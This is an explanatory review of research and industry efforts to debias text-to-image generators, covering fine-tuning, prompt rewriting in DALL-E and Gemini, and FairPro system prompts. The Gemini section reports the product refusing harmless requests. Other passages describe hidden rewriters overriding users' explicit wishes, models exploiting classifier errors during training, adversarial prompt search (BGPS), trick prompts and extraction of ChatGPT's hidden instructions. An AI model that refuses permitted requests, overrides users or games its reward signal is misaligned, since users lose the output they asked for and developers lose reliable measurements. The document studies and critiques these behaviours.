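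Two later methods try to fix weaknesses in learned tokens. *FairQueue* (2024) focuses on image quality and amplifies the denoiser's attention to parts of the prompt, so it intervenes deeper inside the model than a learned token does. *AITTI* (2024) uses a small network to produce a different token for each concept, because one fixed token may not suit concepts with opposite defaults. Shen and colleagues' five tokens seem to have worked across such concepts, perhaps because the team trained them on 1,000 occupations. An earlier attempt that they cite used only one.

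### How far the training carries over

The version trained on both gender and race faced several kinds of prompts that it hadn't seen in training. These are the bias scores before and after:

| Test prompts | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| New occupations in the training template | 0.67 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.09 |
| Two people in the same occupation | 0.43 → 0.18 | 0.45 → 0.15 |
| Three people in the same occupation | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.44 → 0.19 |
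| 40 captions from the web | 0.60 → 0.32 | 0.39 → 0.30 |

The training carried over well to images of several people, even though it had used only the largest face in each picture. It worked less well on web captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." and "bartender at willard intercontinental makes mint ...". On these, the gender gap still fell by almost half, but the race score fell by less than a quarter, compared with almost four-fifths with the template prompts. Results also varied a lot between captions. The gender gap for a chef in a white coat fell from 0.84 to 0.03, while the gap for a flamenco dancer fell only from 0.76 to 0.59. Shen and colleagues conclude that the effect generalises to such prompts, but the results support this only weakly for race.

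Adding more varied prompts to the training data helps. One version was trained on prompts for occupations, sports and personal descriptions, as well as occupation prompts with added style or context. On new occupation prompts with added style or context, it reduced the race score from 0.37 to 0.19. On sports prompts, it reduced the race score from 0.38 to 0.11 but the gender gap only from 0.56 to 0.37. This version also seemed more likely to draw faces that blended male and female features, which may be an easy way to satisfy a loss that pushes towards both.

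The target shares can be unequal. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues aimed for 75% young and 25% old people, divided at about age 39, while balancing gender and race. The resulting share of old people was 24.8%. They set the age target within each combination of gender and race because the model could otherwise have met it by generating young White women and old Black men.

The same experiment showed that training on some attributes can disturb another. Balancing gender and race without an age target reduced the share of old people from 20.2% to 14.7%. *Debias Anything* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a later test of this fine-tuning method on four occupations. On a discrepancy score where 0 is perfect, the method scored 0.050 for gender and 0.198 for race but 0.746 for age. All three attributes share one set of image-quality figures, so the scores probably come from a single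 version of the model, perhaps one not trained on age.

### Ordinary prompts that bring the bias back

Tests on a fixed list of prompts can miss wordings that still trigger a stereotype. Plitsis and colleagues built a search method, BGPS, to find them. A language model writes a prompt a token at a time under instructions not to reveal the person's gender. At each step, the software runs the image generator halfway for each candidate continuation, and a simple classifier reads the denoiser's internal activity to estimate which gender is emerging. The search favours prompts $s$ with a high value of

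$$\log P(s) + \lambda \log \bar{P}(\text{man} \mid s),$$

where $P(s)$ is how natural the text is according to the language model and $\bar{P}$ is the classifier's estimate averaged over ten starting noises. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on finding a skew. The first term matters because searches without it tend to return gibberish such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody".

They ran the search on the fine-tuned model that Shen and colleagues released. After a language model helped remove prompts that revealed gender, each method had 100 prompts, with ten images per prompt. The table shows the share of men.

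| Source of the prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' test prompts | 53% | 49% |
| Language model, no search | 69% | 59% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% |
| BGPS, strongest setting | 91% | 76% |

The fine-tuned model was less skewed than the original on every set of prompts. It looked balanced on the standard test but drew men 76% of the time on prompts that never mentioned gender. The search added little, since telling a language model to write subtly biased prompts produced 73%, which is within the margin of error.

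BGPS was less successful at steering the fine-tuned model towards women. Its prompts for women produced 42% women, fewer than the 51% on the standard prompts. So although the training had weakened associations with both genders, the associations with men were easier to bring back.

The racial mix moved away from its target even without a prompt search. On the standard prompts, 28% of the people in the fine-tuned model's images were classified in the group labelled White, close to the 25% target. On ordinary prompts written by a language model, that share rose to 48%, and the share of Black people fell from 23% to 13%. BGPS prompts meant to produce White people reached only about 40%. These results fit the weak result for race on web captions and suggest that the training had fitted the prompt template rather closely.

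The discovered prompts could also serve as training data. In a preliminary test, Plitsis and colleagues trained a debiased model for another 2,000 steps, either on BGPS prompts or on more of the standard ones. On prompts from the strongest search, men made up 47% of the images after training on BGPS prompts and 71% after training on standard ones. On plain language-model prompts, the shares were 45% and 57%. The results are encouraging, but the test looked only for bias towards men, and the model trained on BGPS prompts showed men in less than half of its images even when the prompts were chosen to favour them. It may have become less sensitive to wording that suggests a gender, or it may just have shifted towards women. A search for prompts that favour women would help to settle this, but the published results don't include one for the retrained model.

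### What it costs

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues trained each version for about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors, except the one with an age target, which took 56 hours. In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the cost of such methods "prohibitive", which seems exaggerated for a company that trains its own generators but is realistic for a small newsroom or a hobbyist. They also incorrectly describe Shen and colleagues' method as training on a balanced dataset; it trains on the model's own images.

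People who use the same open model can share a fine-tuned version, and Shen and colleagues published theirs. But changing the target means training again, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FairFlow* that keeping a separate version of the model for every target is impractical. LoRA reduces this problem because each version is a small add-on file, though the file works only with the model it was trained for. Learned tokens have a similar limit. *ITI-GEN* describes its tokens as transferable between models, but the models would need to share a text encoder, because a token has meaning only for the encoder that reads it.

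The method also depends heavily on the classifier, which both defines and measures the groups. Shen and colleagues merged the racial categories in their face dataset into four broader ones because their classifiers could not reliably tell some apart. White, Middle Eastern and Latino people became one group with a target of 25%, so a model could meet the race target exactly without generating a single Latino person. The gender classifier had only two categories, men and women, and both classifiers assessed only faces.

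Training can also exploit the classifier's mistakes. When Shen and colleagues trained the denoiser, the gender classifier labeled some people as the target gender even though they still looked like the other gender to the lead author. Skin texture sometimes got worse too. This version still scored very well, with a gender gap of 0.22 and images much closer to the originals than those from the trained text encoder, perhaps partly because it had learned to change small details that affected the classifier but that people didn't notice. Shen and colleagues recommend training the text encoder or the prompt tokens instead.

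### Newer backbones

Much better generators have replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, but it remains a standard test model for this research. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) uses it to test whether training a few selected layers is enough. Other papers change the objective. For example, *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) fine-tunes towards chosen shares for intersecting groups.

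Newer open generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev use a different kind of denoiser, a transformer that processes text and image together. Researchers have fine-tuned both for demographic balance using reinforcement learning instead of the loss described above. The model generates a group of images, each gets a score, and training makes high-scoring results more likely. Gradients therefore don't need to pass from the classifier back through the image.

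In the version by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, an image's score depends on how common its category is in the group. If $N_k$ of $N$ images show category $k$, each of them gets roughly

$$\log\frac{N - N_k}{N_k}.$$

In a group of eight men and two women, each man scores −1.39 and each woman +1.39. Training used six consumer graphics cards. Results were measured on an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means an even mix of genders, ages and races on both neutral prompts and prompts with loaded words such as "professional" or "poor". Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 0.52 to 0.68 with no loss of prompt alignment. On the most difficult loaded words, it rose from 0.37 to 0.56, so substantial bias remained.

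Chen, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the model was exploiting the reward. The index rose along with the reward, so they concluded that the model wasn't. But both numbers came from the same family of classifiers, so images that fooled the classifiers would have raised both. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) ran a better check, using two automatic evaluators that were not used in training. Their method rewards a set of images for containing a good example of each group, so another example of a group already present adds little to the reward.

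They trained on descriptions of people without occupations and tested on 200 occupations. Racial balance was measured with the fairness score that *FairImagen* also uses, where 1 means equal shares. According to one of the independent evaluators, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.77 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.39 to 0.58 for FLUX.1-dev. Both models maintained their image quality. However, the score pools images across all occupations, which can hide skews within each one. Only 19% of the 16-image batches for a single occupation contained all five racial groups, compared with 9% for the original model and the 86% expected from a perfectly balanced generator.

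When Onoda and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on prompts about people in general, the gender balance for occupations didn't improve, because the model leaned by default towards one gender for people in general and the other for people at work. Training on occupation prompts instead improved the balance.

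## Prompt rewriting in commercial products: DALL-E 2 and Gemini

Companies that run image services can add a gender or an ethnicity to a user's prompt without retraining the model. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 2 in 2022, and the people in its images became visibly more varied. Deciding when to add these terms has proved harder. In 2024 Google's Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers, because Google's attempt to show a range of people also affected prompts whose subject already determined who should appear.

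### DALL-E 2 and the unfinished signs

On 18 July 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI announced a new technique to make images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the announcement, OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked.

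OpenAI's one reported measure of success came from an internal evaluation, in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Taken literally, this means that at most one user in 12 had said so before, but the figure fits a rise from 1% to 12% as well as one from 8% to 96%. The evaluation measured only whether users noticed diversity, not how closely the mix matched the world's population or whether the technique affected other prompts.

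Users worked out the method the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". If software adds "black" to the end of that prompt, it becomes a request for a sign with that word on it. The words are unlikely to have appeared by chance, because image generators of the time rarely produced readable words that weren't in the prompt.

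An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was adding a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". DALL-E 2 therefore used randomly drawn attributes, which in research tests have come much closer to a target distribution than a general request for diversity. Offert and Phan describe a more even spread of gender and race after the change, but the exact proportions are unknown because OpenAI's announcement contained no counts and the company declined to let New Scientist run its own tests.

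Baio's prompt, "a sign that spells", didn't mention a person, so the software should have left it unchanged if the rule worked as OpenAI described. The software seems to have applied the rule too broadly from the start.

Offert and Phan write that the technique "did not fix the model but the user." That's a fair description of the July change, though OpenAI had also tried to correct the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that filtering the training images had created or amplified demographic biases. The company corrected for that, but only to stop the filtered model from being more biased than an unfiltered one. It left the bias in the original images for later research.

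### The rewriter in front of DALL-E 3

OpenAI documented DALL-E 3's rewriting step in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, a language model (GPT-4, at launch) writes a more detailed prompt and sends that to the generator. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly White, young and female, so OpenAI changed GPT-4's instructions to make it describe more varied people.

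OpenAI scored several versions of the rewriter on how well they followed its own guidelines, including whether they added gender and race to the right prompts. The new instructions raised the score only from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewrite by GPT-4 raised it to 75.3, and one by a specially trained GPT-3.5 raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 to keep the system simple and fast. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so they can't be used to tell how often the launched version made mistakes.

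An early rewriter mistakenly added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young White woman with freckles to a scene of "tiny potato kings". Correctly targeted additions also had side effects. When OpenAI changed "an elderly gentleman" in a park to "an elderly Japanese gentleman", the blurred background changed along with the man. The company acknowledged that rewriting can alter a prompt's meaning and carry its own biases, and that its chosen demographic mix might not match the population of any particular place.

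The target also changed in ways users could not see. Popular AI (2026), in *ChatGPT image bias*, reports that Derek Leben extracted ChatGPT's image instructions in December 2023. The instructions called for different ancestries with "EQUAL probability", a very different target from the world-population weights of 2022. By the next month the rule was gone. In its March 2025 documentation, OpenAI still aimed for a broad range of people but gave priority to a user's explicit preferences.

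Rewriting complicates research on DALL-E 3, because it may add a gender and an ethnicity to a researcher's neutral prompt before the prompt reaches the generator. Rewriting may be why DALL-E 3 had the least stereotyped defaults of the five models that Raza and colleagues tested. But it can't have worked everywhere, since Bonna and colleagues got almost only men from DALL-E 3.

### Gemini in February 2024

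Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that it wouldn't draw White people (Gizmodo, *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery*, 2024). Some accused the product of anti-White bias. Google paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published an explanation the next day.

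Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, attributed the errors to two separate failures in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. The first failure fits the soldiers and Vikings, and the second fits the refusals to draw White people. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted to exclude any group.

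Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* called this a "partial explanation", which seems right because Raghavan never mentioned prompt rewriting or identified the component that Google had tuned. "Tuning" often means training a model's weights further, but OpenAI used the word in the DALL-E 3 document for editing a system prompt, so the term alone doesn't show which method Google used.

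After DALL-E 2, hidden prompt rewriting was an obvious thing to suspect in Gemini, and the evidence for it is decent but circumstantial. Gemini's image feature used a separate generator, Imagen 2, so a language model could have added words to the prompt before the generator received it. Google later documented a language-model rewriter for newer versions of Imagen. Adding a word like "Black" to the prompt would also explain a Black Viking, whereas retraining would have had to overcome the generator's strong association between Vikings and white people. Rewriting and retraining could both be involved if Google trained Gemini's language model to write more diverse prompts. The refusals probably came from the chatbot or its safety rules, since an image generator on its own only produces images.

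Google let Gemini generate images of people again in August 2024, first for paying subscribers and with a newer generator, Imagen 3. Raghavan had promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but he didn't say how the company would distinguish prompts that should show a range of people from those that shouldn't. Google has since moved to image models called Nano Banana, and its sample prompts for them include people.

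### When is an attribute really open?

OpenAI's stated test for DALL-E 2 was whether the prompt specified race or gender. That works for potato kings only if the software first checks that the prompt is about people, and it fails whenever the context settles something that the words don't. Three short prompts show the difficulty:

| Prompt | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a software engineer" | Open | Open | Adult, otherwise open |
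| "a 1943 German soldier" | Settled by the context | Almost entirely settled by the context | Open within military age |
| "my grandmother" | Stated | Has one right answer, which the system doesn't know | Probably older, but also a fact about one person |

Adding a demographic attribute to the software engineer prompt doesn't contradict the request, but someone still has to choose the target mix. The rewrite also has to fit the rest of the conversation. If the user has already described the engineer as the hero of a picture book, randomly choosing her attributes again for each page would make her look like a different person. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in July 2022 that a character's ethnicity kept changing between images for a storyboard.

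The soldier prompt contains no word for race or gender, so a simple word check would treat both as open. If the software then chose evenly among two genders and five racial groups, only one image in ten would show a White man, although nearly all German soldiers in 1943 were White men. Exceptions included the few thousand Indians in the German army's Free India Legion, and a user who wants to see one of them can ask. A random draw would make the exceptions look typical, which is a worse error in a history lesson than leaving them out.

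No demographic distribution is correct for "my grandmother", because the user means a particular person whose race the prompt doesn't state. Adding an ethnicity will often be wrong, and so will leaving the choice to the generator's default. Guessing from the user's name or location would bring back the stereotyping that the rule was meant to reduce. A chatbot can ask what she looks like or use a photograph, but a rewriter that has only the prompt "draw my grandmother, please" can do little to make the picture resemble her.

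A language model should handle these cases better than a word list because it has learned something about history and families. That knowledge doesn't help if its instructions are to diversify every person. Gemini could presumably have described who fought in the German army, but its pictures of German soldiers were still wrong.

Changing the generator instead of the prompt has the same problem. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning method pushes each batch of images towards a target demographic mix, using the same formula for a butcher as for a soldier in 1943. The researchers decided where to apply the target by choosing modern occupations as training prompts, but the effects spread to captions outside the training set and could reach historical prompts too. Their learned tokens could cause the same problem if a company put them before every prompt, including the one for the soldier.

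A developer could also train on historical prompts and penalise any change in those images. Someone would still have to choose which prompts count as historical, and correcting a bad choice would require more training, whereas editing a rewriter's instructions takes minutes. OpenAI's correction for its data filters is an exception. It aimed to restore the mix that the unfiltered images would have produced, so nobody had to decide which prompts were open, but it also can't make the model less biased than the original data.

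### The argument over hidden rewriting

Critics of the DALL-E 2 change objected partly to its secrecy. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the public can't judge how much bias a model has inherited if companies don't explain how it works. Hidden rewriting makes bias harder to judge, because it can produce varied pictures without changing the generator's own defaults. Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI's fix mainly served the company's commercial interests and concealed racial injustice instead of confronting it.

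Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a "sticking plaster" that left the underlying culture as it was. She is probably right, but retraining a model also leaves that culture as it was. Her objection applies to relying on technical fixes in general, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

Users have a more practical complaint that the images don't match their requests. In January 2024 a developer asked DALL-E 3 for a child named Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt gave the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern identities, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could stay unspecified. In 2025 an Adobe Firefly user reported unwanted demographic mixtures in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. Popular AI collected both cases, but they are individual complaints and don't establish how often the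 problem occurs.

Rewriting can also interfere with what users want for reasons unrelated to demographics. In a Microsoft study, 1,891 participants wrote prompts to reproduce a target image, and automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. However, the task best represents people who know exactly what they want, and a user who types "a firefighter" may not.

The companies' best argument is that leaving a prompt unchanged isn't neutral, because the training data then determines who appears. In OpenAI's early trial, that meant mostly young White women. Raghavan argued in a post that Google's users come from all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. This is persuasive for vague prompts about people in general. He also accepted that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog"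 should get one.

A company can correct a skewed default and still show users the words it added, as OpenAI's later products did for developers. OpenAI kept the DALL-E 2 method secret, but users discovered it with trick prompts in less than a day. A sentence in the announcement could have told them. Disclosure solves only part of the problem, though, since Kate's developer could read the rewritten prompt but still had to ask how to stop the rewriting.

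### What developers can see and switch off

Current documentation is much more open about the existence of rewriting than OpenAI was in 2022, but developers' control over it varies:

| Service | Can developers read the rewritten prompt? | Can they turn rewriting off? |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, through a chat model | Yes | No documented switch |
| OpenAI, calling the image model directly | The response format has a field for it | No chat model to bypass |
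| Google's Imagen 3 and 4 | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words | Yes |

The Azure entry comes from Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*. For OpenAI's own service, *Image generation*, the guide to the image tool, explains that the chat model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance". Developers can compare their original prompt with the revised version in the "revised_prompt" field to see whether the chat model added an ethnicity, but not why.

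Developers can avoid the chat model by using OpenAI's Image API, which the company's developer overview, also titled *Image generation*, recommends for producing a single image from one prompt. OpenAI's sample response for this API also includes the "revised_prompt" field. Calling the image model directly removes one known rewriter, but the prompt may still be changed before it reaches the model, although the field alone doesn't prove that it is.

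Google gave developers more control over prompt rewriting in Imagen. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a language model added detail to prompts for Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3 by default, but developers could turn this off by setting "enhancePrompt" to false. Google warned that images might then be worse or match the prompt less well. Google Cloud's *Turn the prompt rewriter off* describes a similar switch for the Veo video models. Researchers can use such a switch to run the same neutral prompt with and without rewriting and measure how much of the demographic mix comes from the rewriter.

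Google has since deprecated every Imagen model. Its *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* scheduled the shutdown from 17 August 2026 and directed developers to the Nano Banana models, which are part of Gemini. The basic code samples in Google's *Nano Banana image generation* send the user's text to the model without a rewriter setting. According to The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models*, developers can control a "thinking mode", which Google recommends leaving off for ordinary images. This mode isn't a setting for demographic changes. A model that both interprets the request and produces the picture can determine a person's gender or ethnicity without writing a revised prompt for developers to read.

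## System prompts in generators that contain a language model

Many newer generators encode the user's prompt with a language model that is also given a fixed system prompt. The system prompt can affect the image even if the language model generates no text. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) argue that these system prompts add demographic bias and that replacing them for each request removes some of it. Their method, FairPro, made the people in the images more varied, but most sets of images remained very unbalanced. The evidence that the original system prompts cause much of the bias is weaker than Park, An and colleagues suggest.

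### How the instruction reaches the image

Qwen-Image combines a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, with a denoiser that has 20 billion. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the system prompt begins "Describe the image by detailing the color" and then lists shape, texture, spatial relationships and other features. The user's words follow. The language model's last layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word), and these hidden states form the text embedding passed to the denoiser.

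The software then discards the hidden states for the system prompt and keeps only those for the user's words, as *i1* (2026), a paper on building an open image generator, explains. The instruction still has an effect because this kind of language model computes each token's numbers from everything that came before it. "Nurse" therefore gets a different embedding after a different instruction. Park and colleagues write this as

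$$e = f(u; s), \qquad x = g(e, \epsilon),$$

where $u$ is the user's prompt, $s$ the system prompt, $e$ the embedding, $\epsilon$ the starting noise and $x$ the image.

SANA1.5, a small, fast open generator, has a much longer system prompt. It instructs the language model, Google's Gemma 2, to produce an "Enhanced prompt", and gives an example that expands a prompt for a sleeping cat by describing the cat as small, fluffy and white. But the generator uses Gemma 2's hidden states directly, so Gemma 2 never writes the enhanced prompt, and developers can't read it as they can read DALL-E 3's rewritten prompt.

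None of the four default system prompts that Park and colleagues list specifies whom to depict, so any demographic effect must come from associations that the prompts bring out in the language model.

### Models with and without a language model

To measure the effect, Park and colleagues built CompBias (called SysBiasBench in one version of the work), a benchmark of 1,024 prompts, with 256 at each of four levels of detail. They generated ten images per prompt with eight models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Kontext use older text encoders, while SANA1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2 use language models. They used Llama 3.2 to label gender, age, ethnicity and appearance automatically.

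The bias score measures how far the observed shares are from equal, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two genders it equals $|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the share of women, so a score of 0.9 means that about 95% of the people have the same gender. Even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.25 for gender, because ten images rarely split exactly in half.

Park and colleagues also published scores from a second judge, InternVL3, for six of the models. Averaging them gives:

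| Prompt level | Example | Four models without a language model | SANA1.5 and Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "A botanist" | 0.793 | 0.847 |
| One attribute | "An Asian botanist" | 0.820 | 0.864 |
| Attribute and context | "An Asian botanist is listening to music" | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| Expanded | A long description written by a language model | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| All prompts | | 0.824 | 0.865 |

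The two generators that contain a language model were more biased at every level, but the overall gap was only 0.04. The other four differed almost as much among themselves, from 0.806 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 0.842 for FLUX.1-Kontext. The generators also differ in size, training data and denoiser, so the comparison can't show that the language model is responsible. Showing that would require training the same generator twice, with a different text encoder each time.

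More detailed prompts raised both bias and prompt alignment. Between the neutral and expanded prompts, Qwen-Image's CLIP alignment score rose from 0.277 to 0.317, and its bias score from the main judge rose from 0.859 to 0.940. Park and colleagues see a trade-off in which following the text more closely makes the people less varied. This may be partly true, but CLIP scores also tend to rise with prompt length, as they acknowledge. SANA1.5 was an exception to the pattern, as its alignment rose from 0.275 to 0.330 while its bias score from the same judge fell slightly, from 0.857 to 0.848.

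Some expanded prompts were also no longer neutral. The language model that wrote them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turned an agricultural scientist into "a middle-aged man with a neatly trimmed beard" and a home health aide into a woman in her late 40s. A generator that follows these descriptions will draw ten men or ten women and get the worst possible gender score. The stereotype in these cases comes from the prompt, and every generator in the test received the same prompts. That may be why the gap between the two groups halves, from 0.054 on neutral prompts to 0.027 on expanded ones.

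### Naming one attribute can narrow the others

The second level of CompBias adds one attribute to each occupation, as in "a female civil engineer", and the bias score covers only the remaining attributes. When the prompt named a gender, the main judge's score for those attributes rose from 0.857 to 0.909 for SANA1.5 and from 0.859 to 0.900 for Qwen-Image, which suggests that naming a gender also affects other attributes. For example, Park and colleagues report that female civil engineers often came out white and blonde, although the prompt mentioned neither.

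This spillover also occurs in generators without language models. By the second judge's scores, it was larger in the two Stable Diffusion models (an increase of about 0.05) than in SANA1.5 or Qwen-Image (about 0.02). FLUX.1-Kontext was the only one of the six whose score fell. The spillover probably occurs because pictures of female engineers in the training data are less varied than pictures of engineers in general, so the extra word restricts the generator to a narrower set.

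This is a practical problem for anyone who uses explicit attribute prompts. A company could add "female" to half its prompts for images of engineers, reach an equal gender split, and end up with fewer ethnicities than before. The obvious remedy is to sample gender, ethnicity and age together and write all three into the prompt, though each added word may have its own side effects. Fine-tuning can cause the same kind of problem. Shen and colleagues widened the gender gap when they trained on race alone.

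### Does the system prompt carry the bias?

Park and colleagues looked for the system prompt's influence at several stages before the image is generated, starting with the text embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of male words (such as "man" and "his") and of female words, then measured how similar each neutral prompt was to the two averages. With the default system prompt, the similarities were 0.712 for male words and 0.682 for female words. Without it, they were 0.705 and 0.692. Removing the system prompt thus reduced the gap between male and female words from 0.030 to 0.013, while overall similarity hardly changed.

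In another test, the language model chose between a sentence describing a worker as a man and one describing the worker as a woman. When the researchers removed the system prompt, 27% of the male-leaning occupations and 36% of the female-leaning ones became neutral.

Park and colleagues also had the language model continue from the system prompt and the user's words. The output often contained gendered words that the user hadn't typed, and removing the system prompt made such words much rarer. This drop is hard to interpret because, as they explain in one version of the paper, the model can't produce coherent text without a system prompt, so there may have been fewer sensible descriptions of people. They judged Qwen-Image's language model unsuitable for this test because it often replied that it could only see a blank image.

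Finally, Park and colleagues compared this decoded text with the images. The demographic attributes matched in 64% of cases, which they take as a sign that the bias arises in the text stage and spreads to the image. But the generator never receives the decoded text, so the match may only reflect a bias that the language model and the denoiser share. Chance can also produce a lot of agreement. If 80% of the texts described men and 80% of the images showed men, and the two were unrelated, they would still match 68% of the time.

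Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, ran a better test of a related step, the prompt revision in commercial products. They took everyday prompts set in the United States, Britain, Australia and India, and versions rewritten by GPT-Image-1.5's revision step. They then gave both versions to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, with all other settings the same. FLUX.2 has its own system prompt, but that should affect both versions, so any consistent difference between the images had to come from the revised wording. They concluded that the revision itself adds cultural stereotypes. The study examined national culture, not gender or race.

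Park and colleagues removed the system prompt and generated the images again. The bias score on neutral prompts fell slightly, from 0.857 to 0.847 for SANA1.5 and from 0.859 to 0.845 for Qwen-Image. If scores from the two judges are comparable, these drops are about a fifth to a quarter of the gap between models with and without a language model on those prompts.

Most of the evidence from embeddings and text concerns gender, but SANA1.5's gender score across all four levels rose from 0.906 to 0.916. On 100 prompts from TIBET, an older benchmark, it fell from 0.933 to 0.899. The system prompt clearly changes the embedding, but its effect on who appears seems small and inconsistent. In one version of the paper, Park and colleagues called system prompts "a primary contributor to bias". The project page for a workshop version, *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2026), more cautiously calls them "an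 important pathway", which fits the results better.

### How FairPro works

FairPro replaces the default system prompt with one written for each request. It works in four steps:

1. The software inserts the user's prompt into a fixed meta-instruction and gives this to the language model already inside the generator.
2. The language model considers which stereotypes, demographic assumptions or lack of diversity might result from that prompt.
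3. In the same call, it writes a new system prompt intended to prevent them.
4. The software encodes the user's original words under the new system prompt, and the generator draws the image as usual.

The language model's new system prompts still gave general instructions. For "an accountant", the model reasoned that people often picture accountants as male and middle-aged or older, and it called for various genders, ages, ethnic backgrounds, body types and abilities. For "a dental assistant", it identified the assumption that the person would be a woman and added a warning to avoid gender stereotypes.

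The table shows bias scores averaged over all four levels of CompBias:

| Attribute | SANA1.5, default | SANA1.5, no system prompt | SANA1.5, FairPro | Qwen-Image, default | Qwen-Image, no system prompt | Qwen-Image, FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.771 | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.816 |
| Age | 0.946 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 0.978 | 0.966 | 0.958 |
| Ethnicity | 0.828 | 0.799 | 0.709 | 0.826 | 0.809 | 0.741 |
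| Appearance | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.745 | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.859 |
| Mean | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |

FairPro had the lowest bias score in every row, but the remaining bias is large. The majority gender's average share fell from about 95% to 89% for SANA1.5 and from 96% to 91% for Qwen-Image, so a typical set of ten images would still show nine people of the same gender. Age bias hardly changed. On TIBET, the mean score fell from 0.823 to 0.777 for SANA1.5 and from 0.847 to 0.821 for Qwen-Image.

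FairPro also improved on the default by far more than removing the system prompt did. It must therefore be increasing variety as well as undoing harm from the old instruction, so its success is weak evidence about where the bias came from.

Image quality on general prompts seems to fall only slightly. On GenEval, which tests whether a generator gets details such as objects, counts and colours right, Qwen-Image went from 0.877 to 0.874 and SANA1.5 from 0.785 to 0.784. The results for pictures of people at work are less reassuring. On neutral occupation prompts, CLIP alignment stayed at 0.277 for Qwen-Image but fell from 0.275 to 0.262 for SANA1.5, which also lost some alignment at the other three levels. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that CLIP tends to favour the majority gender in an occupation, which may explain part of that loss.

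The extra language-model call made generation take 5% longer with Qwen-Image and 23% longer with SANA1.5. The relative increase is larger for SANA1.5 because it is faster without the call.

### Simpler alternatives

Park and colleagues tried leaving out parts of FairPro, and also tried rewriting the user's prompt instead. These are the bias scores on neutral occupation prompts:

| What changed | SANA1.5 | Qwen-Image |
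|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| No system prompt | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.872 | 0.880 |
| FairPro without seeing the user's prompt | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| FairPro without step-by-step reasoning | 0.816 | 0.823 |
| FairPro in two calls | 0.791 | 0.801 |
| FairPro | 0.746 | 0.804 |
| Language model rewrites the user's prompt | 0.862 | 0.850 |

Removing the system prompt is the simplest option and adds no delay, but it does very little about bias. It may also reduce accuracy, since the default instruction is meant to improve prompt alignment, though the loss is probably small. Removing it lowered CLIP alignment by about 0.005 in both models, and when *i1* added Qwen-Image's system prompt to two other text encoders, one general score for following prompts rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 100.

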